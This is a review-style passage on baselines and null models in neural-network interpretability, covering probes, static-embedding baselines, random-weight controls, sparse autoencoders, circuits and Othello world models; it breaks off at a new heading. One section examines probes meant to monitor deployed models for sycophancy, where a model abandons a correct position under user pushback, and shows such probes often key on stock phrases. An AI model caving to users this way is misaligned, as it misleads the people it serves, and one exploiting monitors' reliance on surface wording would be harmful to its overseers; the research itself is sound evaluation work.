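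The method is less conclusive on harder tasks. In one, the probe must find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a subject belongs to. The control task assigns each word one of three arbitrary rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simpler probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%. The second probe's extra 3.3 points on the real task could come from grammatical information that the simpler probe can't extract, or from memorisation. Its selectivity of −0.7 doesn't show which.

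### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues point out that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the stored label for each familiar word and the most common label for any new one. If 3% of the words in a test are new and the most common label covers 14% of them, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.86 = 97.4%. Choosing the most selective probe therefore means choosing a poor memoriser. They see no reason to prefer one, since knowing a language involves memorising a lot of vocabulary. The control task also removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting, because "love" gets the same label whether it is a noun or a verb.

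Their main objection comes from information theory. If T is a word's label and R its activations, the information that the activations contain about the label is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known. An imperfect probe makes the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. But as long as no two sentences produce identical activations, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. The activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This holds for almost any network, so the mere presence of information can't show what a network has learned. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy the information is to extract, though they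 don't propose a way to measure it.

Another proposed baseline is to train a second probe on static word embeddings and compare how much uncertainty about the label each probe leaves. For English part-of-speech labels, the total uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A probe on static fastText vectors left 0.39 bits, and one on BERT's activations left 0.23. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT did no better than fastText. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less information than a static vector, because they determine which word it is, so where BERT did worse, its probe must have failed to extract all the information.

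BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages on grammatical relations, such as whether a noun is the subject or the object. Pimentel and colleagues stress that the gain was small, at most 12% of the total uncertainty. That figure is for English, where fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45. Context therefore contributed substantially, since BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

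*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. The study replaced the separate probe with a trained prefix of up to 200 artificial tokens that makes GPT-2 itself output the label, while GPT-2's weights stay fixed. The prefix scored 94.3% on real part-of-speech labels and 74.5% on random ones, which made it the least selective of the three probes compared.

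They then repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Accuracy on the control task fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prefix, from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe. It should have stayed the same if it measured only the probe's ability to memorise. On the real labels, the prefix scored 13.1% with the random network, barely above the 12.6% from always giving the most common label. So the prefix could learn the least by itself, even though it had looked the worst by selectivity.

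Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify words from the activations. It is useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations, but poor for comparing a prefix, which works through the whole network, with a probe that reads only one vector.

### Reading a map from word vectors

A control task is less useful when every test item is new. If a probe predicts the coordinates of cities that were not in its training set, it can't have memorised them, so the more serious alternative explanation is that the cities' names already indicate their locations.

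Gurnee and Tegmark made the best-known claim of this kind in 2024. They trained linear probes on the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the year historical figures died. Across model sizes, the probes reached an R² of 0.88–0.91 for places and 0.79–0.84 for years on held-out names. They saw this as evidence that the models learn representations of the real world and not just a large collection of superficial statistics.

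Barenholtz repeated the analysis on the original 39,585 places and 37,539 people with three sets of static word embeddings. The vector for each name was the average of the vectors for its words, so no network processed the name. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. In the same study, probes on Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the family, reached 0.88 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

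An average of word vectors can carry information about longitude because language varies with place. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places were closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Similarity to a single such word correlated with a coordinate at up to 0.45, and a probe can combine many of these weak clues.

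Word averages can't distinguish Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts. Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors. Each Wikipedia article has its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. These vectors were available for 89% of the places and 63% of the people. The next table covers only those items, which were easier for every method.

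| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
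| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors matched Pythia's R² on places and came close to Llama-2's on years. They compared less well on median error, with a typical place about twice as far from its true position as with Pythia. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large mistakes can offset many small ones.

The entity vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Each vector already represents a specific entity, whereas a model has to infer from the name which Cambridge is meant, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed word associations can support this level of accuracy, not as a fair competitor to the models. The average of Llama-2's own input vectors for a name, taken before any layer has processed them, is a closer match. On the wider set of items,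 this baseline reached only 0.53 and 0.60 for coordinates and 0.52 for years, so most of Llama-2's lead over the word averages comes from processing the name in context.

### Countries, and positions within them

To find out what the lead consists of, Barenholtz built an oracle, a predictor that receives information no real system would have. It takes a place's true country and returns the average coordinates of that country's places in the training set, so Lille and Marseille get the same point in the middle of France. This oracle has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. An R² of 0.88 is therefore possible without any information about where a place lies within its country. For years of death, an oracle that uses only the century reaches an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

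A better test of a map is whether it places cities correctly within a country, such as Lille north of Marseille. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what remained. The country oracle scores 0 by construction. Llama-2's correlations were 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. For year of death, the correlation within centuries was at most 0.12 for either language model or the averaged word vectors.

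However, a probe trained on raw coordinates gets most of its score from identifying the right country, so it may not use finer information. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a linear model could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. This probe ordered places within countries much better, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. The static vectors therefore share some of this finer ordering but can't account for most of it. This is better evidence of geographical detail in Llama-2 than the original R².

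Even good ordering within countries doesn't show that the network has a single map of the world. If the activations only distinguish one country from another, a linear probe can learn coordinates for each country during training, and the map is then in the probe rather than the network. Barenholtz tested for this by leaving one continent at a time out of the probe's training data. If the network has a general direction for "north", a probe trained only on the other continents should still place African cities roughly correctly.

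None of the representations passed. All had negative R², meaning their predictions were worse than giving every place the average position. Llama-2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. The test is severe for the Americas, which lie west of almost everything else, so the probe has to extrapolate. Africa is within the range of the other continents' coordinates, but Llama-2's median error there was still 19.5 degrees of latitude (about 2,200 km), compared with 3 degrees for a random split of all places.

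The results for time were less one-sided. When Barenholtz left out whole periods, Llama-2 had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested had negative scores. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, Llama-2's median error was 97 years with that period left out, about the same as its 101-year error for everyone under a random split. But GloVe's error hardly grew either, from 174 years to 183. A probe can therefore fill in a missing period between two known ones using word associations alone, though less accurately than with Llama-2.

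Barenholtz concludes only that accurate decoding, even on new names, is not enough to distinguish a representation of the world from fixed associations between words. The paper does not claim that language models lack an internal model of the world. The models' advantage over static vectors could come from a richer record of word associations or from something different in kind, and these comparisons can't fully separate the two. Averaging also discards word order, so the static scores are a lower limit on what word associations can achieve. The largest network tested was Llama-2-7B, and much larger models may do better on the held-out continents.

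In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) define a time axis by subtracting the vectors of late texts from those of early ones, then rank other texts along it. For daily news from 2020 to 2025, they compare this axis with one built from randomly chosen dates, which should produce no correlation with time. This control can show that an ordering is not noise, but not that it reflects a concept of time, because the vocabulary of the news also changes with the date.

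### Pain and emotions

The same question arises for claims about internal states, which some researchers connect with the possible sentience or welfare of AI systems. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 2026 that 25 language models had a "pain axis". They computed it by subtracting the average activations for control sentences from the average for sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". Projecting a new sentence's activations onto this axis gave the sentence a pain score.

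They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen painful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On the main set of sentences, the models reached 0.91–1.00. Averaged static vectors reached 0.85–0.88 in Barenholtz's comparison, and the best classifier based on keywords and other surface features reached 0.73. Because keywords did worse than the models, one independent review had concluded that the separation was not lexical. The static vector results show that this conclusion was premature, because a sentence can use vocabulary associated with pain without containing any particular keyword.

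Static vectors also reproduced the evidence that the axis was specific to pain. In the models, the pain direction had an average cosine of only 0.12 with a direction for fear, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. But the controls included frightening sentences, so subtracting them had removed most of the overlap with fear. In a second version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues showed that the cosine rises to 0.58 when both directions use neutral sentences as the baseline. With static vectors, it also rose, from about 0 to between 0.54 and 0.61.

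The models' one clear advantage was in separating pain from intense pleasant experiences. They did so in every case, while static vectors reached an AUC of only 0.66–0.71. Texts about either kind of experience are likely to use words for strong sensations, which makes them harder to tell apart with a method that only averages words.

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) made the claim for emotions in a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters with a given emotion, but forbade it to use the emotion's name or any synonym. The ban was meant to ensure that directions computed from the stories captured the emotion and not the word for it. But the stories can still contain vocabulary associated with the emotion, as when a story about a desperate man mentions his arrest, lost job and departed wife.

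The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another language model had written to the same instructions, covering 12 emotions. Static vectors identified the right emotion in 41–51% of held-out stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. A method that used only the vector for the emotion's name, with no training stories, got 28–33%. These results show that the ban does not remove lexical clues, but not how much Claude adds to those clues, because there is no score for Claude on the same stories.

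Both studies also report that altering activations along these directions changes what the models do. Static vectors can't serve as a comparison for this evidence because they have no behaviour to change.

### Word counts as a baseline for safety probes

Developers want to use probes to monitor deployed models for unwanted behaviour. The simplest text-only null for such a probe is a word-frequency classifier. It represents each text by how often each word appears, gives less weight to words that are common across texts, and learns which words go with which label. It ignores word order and needs no language model.

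Such a classifier can do very well if the behaviour comes with a stock phrase. Suppose that 90% of sycophantic replies contain an apology and only 10% of other replies do. A detector that checks only for an apology then has an AUC of 0.90.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) give a similar example in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. They studied conversations in which a model corrects a false claim or questions an opinion, the user objects, and the model either holds its position or gives in. One sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me! My apologies." The probes read the activations at the end of the conversation, after the model had written its reply.

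| Model and type of sycophancy | Probe (AUC) | Word-frequency classifier (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, facts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma, opinions | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama, facts | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.92 | 0.84 |

For Gemma, the probe does little better than counting words. Baez and colleagues also cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the model gave in. This removed irrelevant text but probably made the telltale phrases easier to detect. Probing the activations just before the reply begins would be a better test of whether the model has an internal signal of sycophancy, because the apology would not yet be in the text.

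The overlap also complicates their main finding. A probe trained on factual sycophancy worked well on opinions in Gemma (AUC 0.91) but poorly in Llama (0.61), which they take as evidence that Gemma represents the two kinds similarly and Llama does not. The probe may instead have worked on both kinds in Gemma because Gemma uses similar phrases for both. Training the word classifier on one kind and testing it on the other would help decide between these explanations. They also have separate evidence from steering. When they added a direction computed from one kind of sycophancy to the activations, the effect carried over to the other kind much better in Gemma than in Llama.

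In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their probes on Llama-3.3-70B far outperformed a word-frequency classifier, with an average AUC above 0.91 on six datasets that included medical notes and posts about mental health.

Two design choices help to explain the contrast with sycophancy. First, GPT-4o wrote the training examples, while the test conversations came from quite different sources. A word that signals danger in GPT-4o's examples may be rare or mean something else in a doctor's notes. Second, McKenzie and colleagues had removed training examples in which particular words, such as "minor" or "trivial", revealed the label. This stops the probe from relying on those words, but it also removes the examples that a word-frequency classifier learns best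 from. The filter may therefore account for part of the gap. Scoring a word-frequency classifier trained on the unfiltered examples would show how large that part is.

The probes still used individual words. One classified a question about leaving with a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers deleted "emergency". A probe can also beat a word-frequency classifier without finding anything in the activations that a careful reader couldn't get from the text. Llama-3.3-70B did better than the probe on average when the researchers asked it to classify the text.

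### Queries where the words point the wrong way

The most direct way to separate a concept from its usual vocabulary is to test items where the two conflict. *Structured but Silent* by Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) uses such items to test probes for what a request requires of an AI agent. The probes make three yes/no classifications of each request: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. Only the last is obviously relevant to safety.

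On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models got all three answers right in 92.5–94.8% of cases. Three text-only baselines trained on the same examples got 83–86%. One counted words, one also used short sequences of words and letters, and one used vectors from a separate sentence-embedding network. A second test used 220 requests with misleading wording. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live data, but the answer is in the request.

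On these requests, the probes scored 58–62% and the baselines 36–39%. The probes' scores fell by more than 30 points, so they too had been relying partly on misleading cues, but their lead over the baselines more than doubled. For Llama, the probe's lead was clearest on requests designed to mislead about whether they would change something, where it got 97% right and the best baseline got 79%. A word counter counts "delete" in both a command to delete a file and a question about deleted files, whereas the activations can reflect the word's role in the sentence. The lead was much smaller on the question about outside information, where the probe got only six more of the 77 requests right, which may be chance.

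Choo and colleagues used a language model to screen the misleading requests for a misleading cue and a clear correct answer, and they fixed the set before testing. They did not use the baselines to select the requests, so the baselines' failure does not result from choosing items the baselines got wrong. That can happen when researchers filter a dataset against a null model.

The same baselines cast doubt on the study's other claim, that the models contain information they do not express. When Choo and colleagues described the three questions in a prompt with four examples, the models classified only 54–69% of the ordinary requests correctly, far below the probes. But a classifier that only counts words got 83% without using any information from inside the models. Like the probes, it was trained on 1,600 labelled examples, which teach the study's particular definitions, such as that "find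 a hotel" does not count as an action even if the user means to book one. Much of the gap between the probes' accuracy and that of the models' own answers could therefore come from the amount of training on the labels.

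## Do interpretability methods find structure in networks that have learned nothing?

A random-weight control repeats the whole analysis on a network with random weights. This network has the same architecture and inputs as the trained one but has learned nothing. Unlike a static word embedding, it produces an output that changes when researchers edit its activations, so it can serve as a null model for causal claims as well as for probes.

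### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the fish's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 independent tests of noise produce about 500 false positives.

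*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, reports the same kind of result in AI. It describes passing 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights, then testing whether the main directions of variation in each layer's activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p < 0.05, though according to the paper they would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

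A probe on the same activations also did better than guessing. This may not be luck, because the activations of a random BERT still depend on which words are in the sentence, and words like "awful" are more common in negative reviews. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones, using the same formula as a permutation test but with random networks in place of shuffled labels. With twenty random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is just below 0.05.

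The paper ran this test with 100 random networks on three probing tasks:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the random networks. The gap did grow in later layers, and probes trained on only 1,000 sentences could miss a small advantage.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better.
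- For the coordinates of places, the paper used the language model Pythia-160M and randomised everything except its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which random layers reduced to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored clearly higher than the random ones.

The last result agrees with Barenholtz's finding that a model's input vectors already contain much of the geographic information. The final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. This shows that the difference is reliable but not that it is large, because the random networks' scores varied so little that even a modest gain would be many standard deviations.

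### What to randomise

Randomising every weight tests only whether a finding requires training at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partial randomisations and recommends that researchers report which one they used. Each suits a different question:

| What the control changes | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| All weights | Does the finding require any training? |
| All layers, but not the word embeddings | Was the information already in the embeddings? |
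| One block of layers | Does the finding depend on what that block learned? |
| The activations, by a random rotation | Is the finding about particular neurons, or would any set of directions do? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier saved copy | When did the structure appear? |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Would the analysis succeed with arbitrary labels? |

Whether a control is useful depends on the claim being tested. Rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can extract, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same output. The probe would score the same on the rotated network as on the original, however much the original had learned. But rotation is a good test of the claim that one neuron represents sentiment, because it mixes that neuron with all the others.

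Researchers can also construct random weights that share selected properties with the trained ones. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses such weights to test why a decoder recovers different amounts of the input from trained and random layers. It matches one property at a time, such as how unevenly a layer stretches its input in different directions. A property counts as the explanation only if matching it removes at least half of the squared gap in recoverability.

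### Pictures of what a network looked at

Random-weight controls became well known through saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. The basic method uses the gradient, which measures how much a class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map at each step with the original map. They also compared networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled labels.

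Gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, did not change even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that marks sharp changes in brightness.

Several other methods in effect multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the weights are. The map therefore shows the shape of the digit even if the gradient is random. With photographs, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the map after randomising several blocks of layers, although the map's positive and negative values had stopped correlating with those of the original map almost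 at once.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a map may reasonably highlight it whether or not the network is trained. The study used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and trained separate networks to classify different objects. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned, even though it failed the original test.

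Passing the test is weak evidence too, because it requires only that the map change with the weights. A map of meaningless noise computed from the weights would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that the rank correlation between its maps and those from randomised networks was low. This supports only the claim that the maps depend on the model's weights, not the paper's stronger interpretation that they show what the model sees.

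### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break activations down into simpler parts. It approximates each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant, each dⱼ is a direction in the space of activations, and zⱼ is its strength. An encoder computes the strengths from x, and a decoder stores the directions. There are far more directions than activations, but training keeps most of the strengths at zero for any one input. Researchers hope that each unit of the autoencoder, called a latent, will then stand for one concept the network uses.

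In a common automated test of this, a language model reads the passages where a latent is most active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

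In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so two occurrences of "Tuesday" had unrelated vectors. Scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test does not give high scores to everything. Random networks evidently scored well because they preserved the identity of each input token, and a latent that responds only to "Tuesday" is very easy to describe.

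Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained from random networks by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is 0 bits if all the activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones, so the random networks' latents did not become more complex with depth. The researchers regard entropy as only an indirect measure of abstractness, since a latent could respond to many tokens without representing any one idea.

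Random and trained networks don't always score alike. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. Another study found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because many of its concepts occur with rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. They don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

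### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the autoencoder instead of the network. They used activations from trained models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first had fixed random directions in its decoder, the second had a fixed random encoder, and the third had directions that could change during training but had to stay close to their random starting points.

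The restricted autoencoders scored about the same as the ordinary ones on three standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, which checks whether a single latent can identify a concept such as the language of a text. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

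Most of the near-ties came from the autoencoders that could adjust their directions, and these were less random than they sound. Their encoders could learn freely, and each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but a direction that turns by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it was originally unrelated to.

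Keeping part of the autoencoder completely fixed usually lowered scores much more. With fixed directions, causal editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and with a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability. On probing, however, an autoencoder with fixed random directions scored 0.70 at one setting, the same as a fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the probing test chooses the best latent from tens of thousands, so some will match a concept by chance.

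Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, a popular design called BatchTopK reproduced the data fairly well, with an explained variance of about 0.67, but recovered only 3 features, while another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

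### Swapping one variable between two sentences

Causal methods should be less likely to find structure that isn't there, because researchers change the activations and observe the effect. One of the most precise is the interchange intervention, which tests whether a network carries out the steps of a proposed algorithm.

The text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers also run the network on "Tom and Ana found a key. Tom gave it to", where the giver was named first. They copy the part of the activations thought to store the giver's position from this run into the run about Juana and Kristi. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now output "Kristi", because the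 copied activations mark the first person named, Juana, as the giver. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

Because the fact may be spread over many neurons, researchers train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and convert the result back into activations. The map is usually a rotation, but the method's definition also allows nonlinear maps.

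In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a restriction on the map, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
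- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets the map identify every input from its activations, and the third lets it choose activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map can then carry out the algorithm itself, like a probe that has memorised its labels. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that researchers could find it by training on limited data.

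The theorem does not cover random networks, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments tested them. On sentences like the one about Juana, flexible non-linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy on untrained Pythia models of every size tested. On a task that compares two pairs of inputs and has two possible answers, they reached over 80% on an untrained network. But with one proposed algorithm for that task, every kind of map stayed at about 50%, even on a trained network. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small for it.

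Two of their results suggest ways to make the method more informative. One is to limit how flexible the map can be. Pythia-410M began to solve the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps scored almost perfectly only when the model was fully trained, whereas the most flexible map did so throughout training. The other is to test the map on new names. Its accuracy was low when the names in the test sentences had not appeared in its training data, which suggests that it had memorised something about particular names.

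Restricting the map to be linear is fair only if the network stores the variable linearly, and researchers often don't know whether it does. A high score from a more flexible map is ambiguous for the same reason as a high score from a more complex probe. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network did on the ordinary task, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

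Another kind of causal claim is that a small part of a network, called a circuit, produces most of the network's behaviour on a task. To test this, researchers keep the connections in the circuit intact and replace the activations elsewhere in the network with those from an altered input. If the output hardly changes, they call the circuit faithful to the full model.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with random ones from the same trained network. They built each random circuit by joining random paths from input to output until it had a chosen number of connections. In a standard version of the test with 100 random circuits, a published circuit passed only if it was more faithful than at least 96 of them.

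The four circuits that researchers had discovered in language models did well. Two came from GPT-2 small, one that handles sentences like Juana's and one that completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the full network's connections.

Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests: whether a circuit does exactly as well as the full model, whether removing it removes everything relevant to the task, and whether it needs all its connections. Two circuits deliberately built into networks passed all three. The GPT-2 circuits passed none, and about half of the connections in the circuit that handles years could be removed without making it less faithful. Shi and colleagues conclude that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

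Removing a circuit proved an unreliable test. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing activations throughout the network with activations from altered sentences did less damage than replacing them only in the circuit. This didn't happen when the activations were set to zero, so the damage depended partly on the replacement values.

Random circuits are a suitable null for a claim about where a trained network performs a computation. They don't show whether the same search would find a circuit in an untrained network, or whether the circuit is the only good explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a behaviour has a unique explanation of this kind. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of small networks found many incompatible explanations, including for random networks.

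The position paper gives the example of a network that copies a yes/no input to two nodes, A and B, and outputs "yes" if either node is "yes". A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because they are the same size. Forcing A to "yes" when the input is "no" shows that the circuit with only B is incomplete, because the real network then outputs "yes" while the circuit outputs "no".

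### What passes through random layers

A method can score as well on a random network as on a trained one and still be finding real structure, because random layers keep much of the structure of their input. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few concept directions, written x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the strengths. An autoencoder that finds those strengths in the random layer's output has therefore found real structure in the input. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look more sparse, though they leave open which effect explains their results.

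Random layers can even make information easier to extract. Suppose a network receives two numbers, each either 1 or −1, and a probe has to tell whether they are equal. A linear probe on the numbers themselves gets at most three of the four cases right. After a random layer of, say, 100 ordinary neurons, it can almost certainly get all four right, even though only the probe has learned to compare the numbers, because the neurons respond to different combinations of them.

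*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT layers contain no information about parts of speech because they scored the same as random layers. Much of that information is already in the word embeddings and is preserved by the random layers. The relevant score is how much the trained network adds beyond that.

Trained and random networks can also get the same score on one measure yet differ greatly in other ways. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared vision networks by each image's nearest neighbours, meaning the images with the most similar activations. These sets of neighbours had an average overlap of 0.83 between two random networks of the same design, but only 0.19 between trained and random networks. Training had therefore changed which images have similar activations, although the overlap doesn't show whether the new grouping reflects an abstract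 rule.

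## Do networks trained on games and routes hold a model of their world?

Some researchers claim that a network trained only to predict the next move in a game, or the next turn on a route, builds an internal model of the board or map. Others think that a long list of correlations between moves could produce the same predictions. Games are a good way to settle the question because researchers can calculate the true state of the game after every move.

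### What counts as a world model

A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, but few people would call that table a model of the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a similar example to argue that a world model should be defined by what a network contains, not how well it performs.

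Their definition starts from a probe. Let w be the state of the world, a(w) the input it produces, f₁ the network up to some layer, and g a simple function, such as a linear probe. The layer contains a world model if, to a good approximation,

g(f₁(a(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the state. For a board game, a(w) is the list of moves so far and φ(w) is the contents of each square.

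Information that a probe can decode would satisfy this equation by itself, so they add further conditions:

- The world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can get φ(w) straight from the input. The map that a probe reads from a language model may fail this condition, since static word embeddings contain a rough one too.
- It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can get φ(w) from the network's output. A network trained to print the board has to contain the board.
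- It is *causal* only if the encoded state determines some aspect of the output, so that editing the state changes the output to match.

The definition covers only the current state. A network can meet it without representing how each possible move would change the board.

### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on moves made long after it was placed.

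In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was a list of tile names such as "C5", with no description of the rules or the board. On new games, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

The researchers then removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and trained a network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out a lookup table of move sequences, because the test sequences were not in its training data. The boards may still have been, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, as the researchers acknowledge. The network could also be using narrow rules that link a tile to a few earlier moves near it, because those rules would work after any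 opening. The untrained network is a poor null for such rules, since it has not even learned that players can't use a tile twice.

### Reading the board and editing it

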